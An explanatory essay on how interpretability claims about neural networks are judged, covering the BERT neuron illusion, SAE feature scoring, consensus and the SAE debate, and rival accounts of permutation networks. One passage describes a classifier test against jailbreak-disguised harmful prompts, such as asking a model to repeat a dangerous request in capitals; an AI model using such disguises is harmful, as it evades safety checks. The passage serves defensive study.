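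Some prominent researchers measure their success by their own impressions. In 2025, Anthropic reported that its circuit-tracing method, which maps how features combine to produce an answer, gave its researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This candid estimate helped readers see the method's limits. But the researchers decided what counted as satisfying, so another team could arrive at a different fraction from the same results.

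### One neuron, three meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) is a well-known warning about such impressions. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, is very small by today's standards. The researchers used a common method for interpreting a neuron: find the sentences that activate it most strongly and look for something they share.

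The Quora sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In those from novels, characters took out or handled objects such as a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who had seen only one of these lists could have confidently given the neuron a misleading label.

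To find out how common this was, the researchers examined lists of ten sentences from four collections of text. Each list contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (an arbitrary combination of neurons), or ten random sentences. Two people judged each list without knowing which kind it was.

| List of ten sentences | Both people saw a pattern | Only one person saw a pattern |
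|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 38% |

The random directions seemed as meaningful as the neurons, so a clear pattern was no evidence that a neuron had a special role. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. The judges also differed greatly in how readily they saw patterns. One found 23 patterns in 40 sets of sentences, and another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

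Most of the patterns were real properties of the sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences that lie furthest in almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection also occupies its own region of activation space, which is why the pattern changes from one collection to another. A real pattern can therefore come from the choice of text.

Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some directions with a consistent meaning. They checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation increased. Within a single dataset, 23–30% of neuron-word pairs showed this pattern, but only 1.9% showed it in all four datasets. The researchers recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

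BERT is now mostly of historical interest, but newer research has related problems. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) criticises automated methods of describing neurons in language models for producing results that are not robust and for assuming that each neuron represents one concept. Its own method allows a feature to have several descriptions.

### Choosing between conflicting explanations

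If two explanations conflict and no test has settled the matter, people have to choose in some other way. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how people do this. They looked at methods such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each piece of input, such as a person's salary, contributed to a prediction, but do not describe the model's internal mechanism. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often seen such methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal where one method indicated that a bankruptcy had counted against the applicant and another indicated that it had counted in the applicant's favour.

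In a second study, 25 researchers and engineers compared pairs of explanations for a neural network that predicted whether a defendant would reoffend. When the explanations disagreed, participants said which they would rely on and why. About a third of the reasons concerned the method's reputation, such as the theory behind it or how recently it was published. In another 32%, participants said one explanation matched their intuition better, and in 23% they said LIME and SHAP suit data in tables.

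Intuition measures how plausible an explanation is, and it can lead a researcher to reject a faithful one. Suppose a network relies heavily on race. An explanation that reveals this may seem wrong to someone who expects the network to rely on previous crimes, even though people hope explanations will uncover faults like this.

Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of responses about everyday work described either an arbitrary rule or no way of resolving disagreements, but only 14 people responded. Seven had personal rules, such as using a favourite method, five had no clear answer, and two suggested measuring how closely each explanation matched the model. Specialists in mechanistic interpretability might do better, since they can run experiments inside the model.

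Feeling that one understands a model is not strong evidence either. Krishna and colleagues cite a study in which data scientists poorly understood popular interpretability tools and could not use them effectively to find faults in models. They also cite a study in which models designed to be easy to interpret sometimes made people worse at noticing and correcting the models' mistakes.

### Many analysts, one dataset

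Even a researcher who relies on measurements has to make many decisions that could affect the result. In a large neuroscience test of this, published in 2020, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people who had made decisions involving risk. As *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* describes, each team answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether a certain brain region was significantly active. The teams chose their own methods of analysis, and *Successful reproduction of a large EEG study across software packages* notes that the teams' results varied.

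In a newer, more encouraging study, *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* (Yücel, Luke and colleagues, 2025), 38 teams analysed recordings from a technique that uses light to measure brain activity. Nearly 80% of the teams agreed on results for whole groups of participants. Teams agreed less about individual participants, though agreement improved with better data. Disagreements came mainly from how teams handled poor data, modelled the brain's response and did their statistics.

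Teams that were more confident in their analysis tended to have more experience, and they also agreed more with one another. This is some evidence for expert judgement, but experts can agree and still be wrong. Agreement was highest on hypotheses that earlier research strongly supported, such as the hypothesis that speech activates the auditory part of the brain, so the teams may have known what to expect. Yücel and colleagues warn that researchers may try several analyses and report only the one that fits their expectations.

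Interpretability researchers have similar freedom. Miller and colleagues identified six design choices in ablation experiments. With only two options for each, a researcher could run the same experiment in 64 ways, and reporting one of them does not show what results the other 63 would have given. One remedy is a "multiverse analysis", in which a single group tries many defensible methods and reports how much the results vary, though someone still has to decide which methods are defensible.

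### Scoring features by hand

Researchers can also make a judgement more consistent by breaking it into parts and scoring each one. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used such a rubric to test whether SAE features are easier to interpret than neurons. They wrote that they had no metric they trusted more than human judgement.

The person scoring a feature looks at text that activates it and at the tokens it makes the model more likely to produce next. After forming an interpretation, the rater gives points for:

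- confidence in the interpretation (0–3)
- how well the strongly activating tokens fit it (0–5)
- how well the tokens that the feature promotes fit it (0–3)
- whether the promoted tokens that fit are clearly separated from any that do not (0–1)
- how specific the interpretation is (0–3)

The maximum is 14 rather than 15, because the fourth item applies only if some promoted tokens do not fit. One feature responds to DNA sequences and promotes tokens such as "AGT" and "GCC". A rater might give the interpretation "DNA sequences" a score of 3 + 4 + 3 + 0 + 3 = 13. Someone who interpreted the feature as "strings of capital letters" might give full marks for fit but only 1 for specificity, totalling 3 + 5 + 3 + 0 + 1 = 12. The scores are similar, but the second interpretation misses what is distinctive about the feature.

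The researchers avoided one cause of the BERT illusion by sampling text from each feature's whole range of activation, not just the strongest examples. They divided the range into 11 equal intervals and scored each one separately. The median score was 12 for the features' intervals and 0 for neurons, which means the rater typically could not even guess what a neuron represented.

This is a large difference, but all the scores came from Adam Jermyn, an author of the paper who had helped write the rubric. He did not know whether he was scoring a feature or a neuron, which reduced the risk of bias. But with only one rater, we can't tell how much scores would vary between people, and the judges in the BERT study varied a lot. The researchers had also excluded 460 of the 4,096 features because those features were never or almost never active. They described their threshold for a "quite interpretable"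 feature, a score above 8, as very subjective.

### Letting a language model do the scoring

Scoring by hand is slow. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, but a large SAE can have millions of features. Bricken and colleagues therefore also used automated interpretation, following a method that Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had introduced earlier in 2023. The language model Claude read examples of text that activated a feature and wrote a description of the feature. Claude then used only this description to predict how active the feature would be on each token of new text.

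The score is the correlation between the order of the predicted activations and the order of the true ones. If the true activations for three tokens are 0, 2 and 7 and the predictions are 0, 5 and 9, the score is 1, because the order is the same. A score of 0 means the two orders are uncorrelated. The researchers used 540 predictions for each feature, and features again scored higher than neurons. Claude also used the descriptions to judge which tokens a feature or neuron promotes. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

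Automation has two advantages over a human rater: other researchers can repeat the procedure with the same model, texts and instructions, and they can apply it to far more features. It also tests a description on text that wasn't used to write it. If a DNA feature is vaguely described as "strings of capital letters", the description will produce wrong predictions for capital letters that aren't DNA, if the new text contains some.

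But researchers still choose the text used to score a description, and this can change what the score means. Bills and colleagues tested descriptions on a mixture of the strongest examples and random text. Since most features are inactive on most text, this mainly tests whether a description can distinguish strong activation from none. Bricken and colleagues included weaker activations, which are harder to predict and more likely to reveal a feature's second meaning. Many researchers now use simpler tests, such as Heap and colleagues' test with marked words or one that only requires predicting whether a text activates the feature. A description may do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

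*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) concludes that choices like these account for most of the variation in scores. In one experiment, two language models described features from the same ten examples, and a single model scored both sets of descriptions. Others limited descriptions to ten words or reworded them without changing their meaning, which would make no difference if scores depended only on meaning. All the descriptions were based on the ten strongest examples, the same kind of evidence that had misled people about BERT.

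*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) also warns that patterns in the evaluation data can produce scores that do not depend on the explanation. Researchers could check for this by swapping the descriptions of different features. If the scores hardly changed, they would not be measuring the descriptions.

Researchers can depend less on any single choice by combining several models and tests. *DECODE* (2026) collects three descriptions of each feature in Gemma-2-9b, an open model from Google, and scores each description in three ways. This gives nine scores per feature, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. *DECODE* also measures how much the three descriptions agree. A language model that scores its own descriptions may favour them, but *DECODE* argues that the risk is smaller here because the scorer has to classify examples instead of giving an opinion on quality.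 If a description scores 0.9 on two tests and 0.55 on the third, someone still has to look at the examples and decide whether the description is wrong or the third test is unsuitable for that feature.

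## What does agreement among researchers add?

A claim that many researchers accept may be safer to believe than one that rests on a single person's judgement. How much safer depends on how the researchers came to agree.

### When agreement is evidence

Suppose 11 researchers are judging whether a certain circuit causes a chatbot's refusals, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If they judge independently, the probability that the majority is right is

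Σ C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.75, for k from 6 to 11

Here k is the number of researchers who are right, and C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 11. The majority is right about 75% of the time, more often than any of its members. With 101 researchers, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet published this result, now called the jury theorem, in 1785.

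If all 11 rely on the same study, they are right or wrong together and the figure stays at 60%. It also stays at 60% if only six of them accept the study's conclusion without checking it, because those six are a majority and the other five can't change the verdict, however carefully they work.

Researchers who work separately can still share a weakness. If a popular method misleads them so that each is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of 11 researchers is right about 25% of the time, and a larger group is right even less often. In the BERT study, for example, pairs of judges usually agreed that they saw a pattern even in the sentences for random directions.

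The jury theorem makes discussion look like a threat, because people who talk to one another are no longer independent. The philosopher Helen Longino argues that discussion is what makes science objective. A researcher can't easily notice an assumption that everyone around her shares, so someone with a different view has to point it out. Longino thinks a consensus can qualify as knowledge if the community meets four conditions:

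- It has recognised forums where people can criticise evidence, methods and assumptions.
- It changes its beliefs over time in response to criticism, and does not merely tolerate it.
- It has public standards that critics can appeal to.
- Its members have equal intellectual authority, so a view can't win just because powerful people hold it.

Another philosopher, Kevin Zollman, used a computer model to study how quickly scientists should share results. The scientists in his model choose between an old method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be better or worse. Each uses the method she believes is better, then updates her beliefs from her own results and those of the colleagues she hears from. Suppose the new method is better but happens to do badly in its first trials. If everyone hears about every result at once, they may all abandon it, and then nobody collects the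 data that would correct the mistake. If each scientist hears from only two neighbours, the early results spread slowly. Someone who hasn't heard them may keep testing the new method, get better results and persuade the others to return to it.

Zollman found that loosely connected groups took longer to agree but were more likely to settle on the better method. In 2017, Sarita Rosenstock and colleagues showed that this advantage depends on the settings of Zollman's model and appears mainly when the problem is hard, such as when the two methods differ only slightly.

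Science may not need consensus. Solomon (2001), in *Consensus in Science*, points to many historical cases of progress without it. According to *Commentary from Miriam Solomon*, a conference abstract summarising her position, she thinks support for each view should be proportional to its empirical success. If one theory accounts for three-quarters of the successes in a field, some researchers should still work on its rivals. Everyone should agree only if one theory has all the successes. The historian Naomi Oreskes objects in *The devil is in the (historical) details* that arguably no theory has ever met this standard, not even plate tectonics, Solomon's ideal case. She adds that people have used dissent as a political tool, for example to cast doubt on the link between tobacco and cancer.

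### The rise of sparse autoencoders

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied SAEs trained on a small, one-layer transformer. In May 2024, Anthropic announced in its Transformer Circuits Thread that it had extended the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and that scaling up SAEs had been a major priority for its interpretability team. The team amplified features related to the Golden Gate Bridge, which made the model mention the bridge in all its answers. Changing a model's activations to push its output towards a concept is called steering.

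*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) notes that Anthropic's work often becomes a focus for the field, and gives the flurry of papers on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as an example. Google DeepMind's interpretability team was among the groups that followed. In a progress update, it named two main goals, scaling SAEs to larger models and studying their basic science. It then released a large collection of SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) explains that the high cost of training such a collection had limited research outside industry.

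Some evidence favoured SAEs. People and language models both found SAE features easier to interpret than neurons, and amplifying a feature could change what a model wrote. In a few cases SAEs had helped with a practical task, such as removing a gender bias from a classifier. But few researchers had compared SAEs with simpler ways of doing the same job, and nobody had a list of a model's true features to check the results against. In August 2024, Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, wrote that the rapid convergence on SAEs seemed premature, because they had no record of empirical successes that would justify neglecting other methods.

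By the standard of the jury theorem, this agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent researchers would have been. Many of them were responding to the same results from one company, and those who couldn't afford to train SAEs had to use the ones that large laboratories released. By Solomon's standard, SAEs deserved some of the field's effort, but probably less than they received.

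### What AxBench measured

In January 2025, a group based mainly at Stanford, which included Potts, published *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). *AxBench* directly compared how well different methods could detect a concept in text and steer a model towards it. The concepts came from the existing labels of Gemma Scope features, with 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models.

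For detection, a language model wrote passages that contained the concept. Some passages without it were difficult cases that used a related word in a different sense. The score is the probability that a method rates a random passage with the concept higher than a random passage without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

For steering, each method had to make the model work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for use of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

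score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. Any rating of 0 makes the overall score 0, so a fluent essay about the Golden Gate Bridge gets 0 if the user asked for a soup recipe.

| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
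| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The difference-in-means method averages a model's activations on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. This simple calculation beat SAEs at both tasks. Telling the model to include the concept was by far the best way to steer it.

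A prompt doesn't explain a model's internals, so better steering by prompting does not show that SAE features are wrong. The detection scores are more relevant to correctness. A label such as "Golden Gate Bridge" is an interpretability claim about a feature, and a score of 0.695 means that these features often failed to distinguish texts about the labelled concept from other texts. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and used examples to choose the feature that best matched each concept, the score rose to 0.917, although steering did not improve. The higher score suggests that many of the features were useful detectors with the wrong labels. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor automatic labels were at least partly responsible for the low scores.

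### Google DeepMind's negative results

Two months later, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs had done poorly in their own test. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts disguised by jailbreaks. They compared SAE features with a linear probe that could use all of a layer's activations. They trained both on about 4,000 prompts, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources with unfamiliar jailbreaks. Some test prompts looked harmful but only asked the model to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters or suggest synonyms for its key words.

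The linear probe scored above 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts, on the same scale as the detection scores in AxBench. A single SAE feature could not even fit the training data. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts, and additional training on chat data closed only about half the gap. The researchers had expected SAEs to have an advantage on these prompts, because if SAE features correspond to the model's own concepts, a classifier that uses only a few of them should pick up what matters and ignore accidental patterns in the training data.

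SAEs did help in one way, by revealing that only the harmless prompts in an early version of the data contained questions, so a classifier could have identified them by their question marks. Smith and colleagues corrected this and other formatting differences before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

The team concluded that SAEs were still useful for exploring data and unexplained behaviour but were unlikely to transform interpretability, and that the field had probably invested too much in them. It gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority, and doubted that the "true concepts" some people had hoped to find inside models exist.

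Samuel Marks, who had led the auditing game with a hidden objective, disputed this reading of the test. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not help a classifier cope with unfamiliar prompts. If so, the result is weak evidence about whether SAEs break down activations correctly, and better evidence about whether interpretability is useful for this task. Another commenter suggested that a model might have its own concept, slightly different from what people mean by "harmful intent". An SAE that captured the model's concept correctly would then do worse than a probe trained on the human one. As a better test of an explanation, the commenter proposed checking whether SAE features predict what the model does, such as whether it refuses a request.

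### Did evidence or influence change people's minds?

In 2026, Potts argued that most criticism of SAEs had carried little weight until influential members of the movement joined in. Opinion then turned against SAEs abruptly and, in his view, irrationally, as if evidence that one tool had limited uses discredited the whole field. He dates the end of SAEs' dominance to March 2025, when the DeepMind post appeared. The team's later turn to a pragmatic vision for interpretability further damaged SAEs' reputation. Potts thinks a field without agreed benchmarks is especially prone to such fashions, because well-known groups get attention whatever they do, while others must justify every assumption.

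Potts is not a neutral observer, since he helped create AxBench and distributed alignment search, a rival to SAEs, and he admits to some sour grapes about Anthropic's influence. But in 2024, before opinion turned, Saphra and Wiegreffe also remarked on how closely other researchers followed Anthropic.

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind wrote that their own results would not have been enough to make them change direction. They also cited several negative results from other groups, including AxBench, so at least one influential team took outside criticism seriously. In the comments, one of them added that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had turned out to have many technical flaws, and that their few practical successes seemed contrived or involved only discovering things. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reported that the apparent advantages of SAEs in difficult classification tasks disappeared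 when the researchers compared them with good, simple alternatives. They say in a forum post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, that they "really wanted SAEs to win", which makes their negative conclusion more convincing.

Both accounts could be true. DeepMind's researchers may have responded to the evidence while many others responded to DeepMind. We can't tell from the timing, because AxBench had been public for only two months when the DeepMind post appeared. Potts would have a stronger case if a similar result from outsiders had gone unnoticed for a year.

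The new agreement had some of the same weaknesses as the old one. AxBench and the DeepMind study both used Gemma Scope, so a fault specific to those SAEs could have affected both. However, Smith and colleagues also trained new SAEs and still got disappointing results. In Zollman's model, a community can be just as hasty in abandoning a good method as in adopting a bad one. If everyone had given up on SAEs in 2025, nobody would have found out whether better labels could rescue them.

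Some researchers kept trying to steer models with SAE features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled Gemma Scope features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag and used that tag as the label. They then steered a Gemma 2 model with these features and scored the results using AxBench's method. On several forums, SAEs did about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, which had far outscored them in 2025. When they tested 100 random features with their original labels, the scores were about as low as in AxBench, which suggests that the choice of features and labels explains the improvement.

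The improvement has limits. According to the paper's subtitle, SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines", but they still did worse than prompting, the simplest baseline. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches that passed their filters, so their results show what well-chosen features can do, and a typical feature may do much worse. They acknowledge that steering damages a model in a controlled way, which makes it unattractive for commercial products. They think it is useful for research instead, because it can show whether a label describes what a feature does or only reflects the texts someone happened to examine.

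*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) offers another way to reconcile the results. In both AxBench and the DeepMind study, researchers started with a concept they already had and tested how well SAEs could detect or control it. The paper argues that SAEs are bad at this but good at revealing concepts that nobody thought to look for. DeepMind's researchers largely agree that SAEs have done best at discovery. They disagree with the paper mainly about how much of the field's effort this justifies spending on SAEs.

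Researchers had also hoped for different things from SAEs. Marks distinguishes those who wanted a complete and accurate list of a model's features, which they could search for signs of danger, from those who, like him, saw SAEs as a sophisticated way of grouping activations. "The field believed in SAEs" therefore covers at least two beliefs. The evidence in 2025 gave the first group good reason to change its mind, but gave the second much less.

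### Whose agreement would count?

The philosopher Boaz Miller asks when a community can be said to have a consensus, and when that consensus shows that the community knows something. Interpretability researchers would have to answer the first question before claiming a consensus, because for years they worked in two communities that barely spoke to each other.

Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how this happened. Academic researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, were analysing the insides of language models by 2016. They founded a popular annual workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018, and a major conference gave the subject its own track in 2020. Chris Olah, who was outside this community, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish his group's study of circuits in image classifiers from work on saliency maps. A year later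 his group turned to language models, which others were already studying with similar methods.

Many of the people who followed Olah came from outside language processing, and some from outside machine learning. They often joined because they feared that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and some opposed formal publication because they thought it might speed up dangerous progress in AI. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, gave millions of dollars in grants. Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that the label "mechanistic" often reflects who wrote a paper more than the methods it used. One popular guide classed activation patching as mechanistic but excluded the fact-editing method ROME, although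 the research behind ROME used activation patching.

Academic researchers complained that the newcomers ignored earlier work and reinvented its tools. In 2018 and 2019, for example, language-processing researchers had found that many probes appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Heap and colleagues published a similar warning about SAEs in 2025, after the method's most popular year. If more SAE researchers had known the older work, they might have tested untrained models sooner.

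By Longino's conditions, neither community's agreement was worth as much as it could have been. Each had forums, but critics from one seldom published where the other would read them, so neither could respond well to the other's criticism. Longino's demand for equal authority is also hard to meet when a few companies have most of the money and the largest models. Yet the separation may have made it easier to test SAEs sceptically, because the Stanford group behind AxBench had its own methods and little stake in them. Zollman's model suggests that a field gains from having such partly separate groups, as long as their results eventually reach everyone.

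The communities have since moved closer together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers from companies, universities and non-profits to describe the field's unsolved problems. Saphra and several other researchers from the language-processing tradition co-wrote *Understanding AI from the Inside* with people who work on AI safety. They describe the communities as converging, but write that the field's standards are "still evolving".

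Researchers disagree about whether the field should have a shared framework yet. Kuhn thought that a mature science has a paradigm, a set of problems, methods and examples that its members take for granted. Olah and Jermyn regard interpretability as pre-paradigmatic, meaning it has not reached this stage, and want researchers to be free to explore without fixed measures of success. Potts has some sympathy with this but thinks a field can stay in such a state for too long. His example is Noam Chomsky's Minimalist Program in linguistics, which is still only a "program" after 30 years. Potts would keep the freedom to explore but add frequent benchmarks that take few resources to run, which would help unknown researchers with unusual ideas get a hearing. He accepts that benchmarks can also encourage people to make small improvements to old methods instead of trying new ones.

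Without a common framework, people can agree on a measurement and still disagree about what it means. In the debate *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, participants estimated that replacing an induction head, an attention head that helps models continue repeated sequences, with a program that does only induction would recover only 10–20% of the performance lost by ablating the head. Nobody challenged the figure. One participant concluded that induction heads do not exist, if the term means heads whose behaviour is well explained as induction alone. Another saw them as evidence that models have an understandable structure, since a random network would contain nothing like them. More measurements of the same kind would not have settled this, because the two used different standards for a good explanation.

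### Agreement and correctness

Researchers can agree on an interpretability claim and still be wrong. In 2024, many researchers hoped that SAE features were the units in which models represent the world, and by 2026 far fewer did. Opinion changed but the models did not, as with Mara and Ben's chatbot. Even on Peirce's view, a community's current agreement can be wrong, because its investigation is not finished. A claim can also be correct without agreement. If Neel Nanda's account of the modular addition network is right, it was right before anyone else had read it.

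But someone who can't check a claim has little besides researchers' agreement to rely on. Suppose a health regulator is deciding whether to approve a medical chatbot, and its developer says that a certain circuit prevents it from recommending dangerous doses. The regulator may not have access to the model's weights, and she probably can't tell whether the developer chose a fair ablation or a strong baseline. If she ignores what other researchers think, she must rely on the developer's word or her own impression, both of which are less reliable. Agreement among researchers can give her a good reason to believe the claim, though it doesn't make the claim correct. She also can't wait until every expert agrees, because an interested party can prolong a dispute for years, as Oreskes's example of tobacco shows.

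The regulator doesn't have to accept a consensus blindly, though. Solomon argues in *Scientific consensus needs dissent* that laypeople can and should examine how experts reached their agreement. This takes less expertise than repeating the experiments. The regulator could ask whether the researchers who agree used different models and tools, whether any of them had hoped for a different result, and how they answered their critics. Someone who asked these questions about SAEs in the summer of 2024 would have learned that much of the enthusiasm came from a few companies' results, and that hardly anyone had checked whether a simple prompt worked better.

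## How have disputes over explanations been settled?

Interpretability researchers have several times published opposite conclusions after studying the same kind of model or agreeing on the same measurements. Some of these disputes ended when somebody found a better explanation. Others shrank when the two sides realised that they wanted different things from an explanation, a difference that no further experiment could have changed.

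### How small networks combine permutations

A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed number of things, such as cards in a row. Suppose four cards are in the order 1 2 3 4. Swapping the first and third cards gives 3 2 1 4, and reversing the row then gives 4 1 2 3. The two steps combine into a single permutation that moves the last card to the front. Reversing first and then swapping gives 2 3 4 1, so the order matters. The permutations of a row of cards form a mathematical group, because any two of them combine into another and each has an inverse that undoes it.

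Several teams have trained small networks to take two permutations of five cards and output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one after the other. There are 120 permutations, and so 14,400 ordered pairs. The network receives each permutation only as an arbitrary label, so it has to learn from examples how permutations combine. Each neuron in its one hidden layer adds a number that depends on one input permutation to a number that depends on the other, and replaces a negative total with zero. The network then uses the neurons' outputs to score each of the 120 possible answers.

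In February 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* that such networks multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. A representation assigns a matrix to every permutation so that multiplying two of the matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. The simplest useful representation assigns a single number, which is 1 if the permutation consists of an even number of swaps and −1 if it consists of an odd number. Two odd permutations combine into an even one, just as (−1) × (−1) = 1. Knowing this number rules out only half of the possible answers. The "standard" representation of the permutations of five cards, which uses four-by-four matrices, is detailed enough to identify the answer.

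According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) for its two inputs and multiplies them to get ρ(ab). It then scores each possible answer c:

score(c) = tr(ρ(ab) ρ(c⁻¹))

Here c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c, and tr is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. For the standard representation, this sum equals the number of cards that ab and c put in the same place, minus one. The right answer puts all five cards where ab does and scores 4, while an answer that is wrong by one swap matches on three cards and scores 2. The algorithm Neel Nanda described earlier for modular addition is a special case of this one, in which the matrices describe rotations.

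The evidence seemed strong. In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, the one-number representation and the standard one accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the output scores. Keeping only this part of the scores reduced the network's error by 70%. Removing the part of the neurons' activations that corresponded to the standard matrix for ab raised the error from almost nothing to worse than random guessing.

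Ten months later, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, reported on networks with the same design and task. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case of the one-number representation. They noticed that the numbers a neuron adds together take only a few distinct values. All the permutations that share a value belong to one coset, a set of permutations with something in common. For example, one coset contains every permutation that moves the top card to the bottom, and another contains every permutation that leaves it in place.

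For example, a neuron can test whether the top card of five ends up at the bottom after two permutations. The first moves the top card to place k, and the second moves the card in place m to the bottom, so the top card ends up there only if k = m. The neuron adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on k, to −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on m. The total is zero if k = m, and any other total means the top card is somewhere else. Because the neuron replaces negative totals with zero, a second neuron with the opposite signs has to cover those cases. Tests for all 25 combinations of card and final place together identify the final order of the cards.

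Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five things and 100 on permutations of six. Over 99% of the neurons showed this pattern to some degree, and removing the others left the accuracy of 126 of the 128 networks unchanged. They argued that most of the evidence for the matrix multiplication account supported their own equally well. In the card example, counting the cards that two permutations put in the same place is the same as counting the cosets of this kind that they share, so both accounts predict the same pattern in the output scores.

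They also pointed to a result that they thought only cosets could explain. When they changed the neurons' rule so that a total of −4 became 4 instead of 0, the network's error fell. This makes sense if any nonzero total rules out an answer.

### A better account and a proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both teams had described the neurons correctly. All the networks they examined had the properties that the two earlier papers reported, but neither paper had explained how the neurons work together. The coset account was incomplete because many sets of values cancel in the right places, but only some of them make a network accurate. It also left out the bias, a fixed number that the network adds to each output score. The matrix account did not explain how neurons that only add numbers and remove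 negative totals could multiply matrices.

Wilson Wu and colleagues found another pattern that connects the two accounts. In the standard representation, the matrices shuffle five evenly spaced points among themselves, just as the permutations shuffle five cards. The network has a neuron, or several that act as one, for each of the 5 × 5 = 25 ordered pairs of these points. The sum of their contributions has a symmetry, in that a candidate's score depends only on how it differs from the right answer and not on which two permutations went in.

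This account also explained why the networks in Chughtai and colleagues' study learned the standard representation much more often than another whose matrices are the same size, a question the study had left open. Wilson Wu and colleagues pointed out that the matrices of the less common representation shuffle at least ten points, so a network needs 100 neurons for it, compared with 25 for the standard one. The number of points, unlike the size of the matrices, predicts which representations networks prefer.

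They then used their account to write compact proofs, which are short calculations that guarantee a minimum accuracy even if the explanation behind them is wrong. Because of the symmetry, a single run of an idealised network shows by how much the right answer outscores the others on every input. The calculation then finds how far the real network could depart from it, and counts the inputs for which the right answer must still score highest.

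The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks trained on permutations of five things, and guaranteed nothing for most of the others. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying every input. A proof based on the coset account guaranteed nothing for any network.

The researchers inspected the networks without a good guarantee and found that many did not fit the new account. In some, a quantity that should have been the same for all the neurons in a circuit varied. Others lacked neurons for some pairs of points. The average guarantee for the 55 networks with neither fault was 91.7%. Wilson Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks. They do not treat the failed coset proof as a refutation, because they had to translate an informal account into a calculation and may have made the calculation too pessimistic.

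They were harder on the experiments that had persuaded Stander and colleagues. They repeated them on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group has no cosets of the kind that the explanation requires, and a network trained on it must be doing something else. The results were nevertheless much the same:

| Change to the network | Accuracy on permutations | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
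|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the numbers learned for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of the numbers for both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign for one input only | 0% | 0% |
| Make negative totals positive instead of zero | 100% | 99.88% |

These experiments could have refuted the coset account, but their results did little to confirm it. Even the fall in error that was supposed to be distinctive of coset use appeared in the networks that cannot use cosets.

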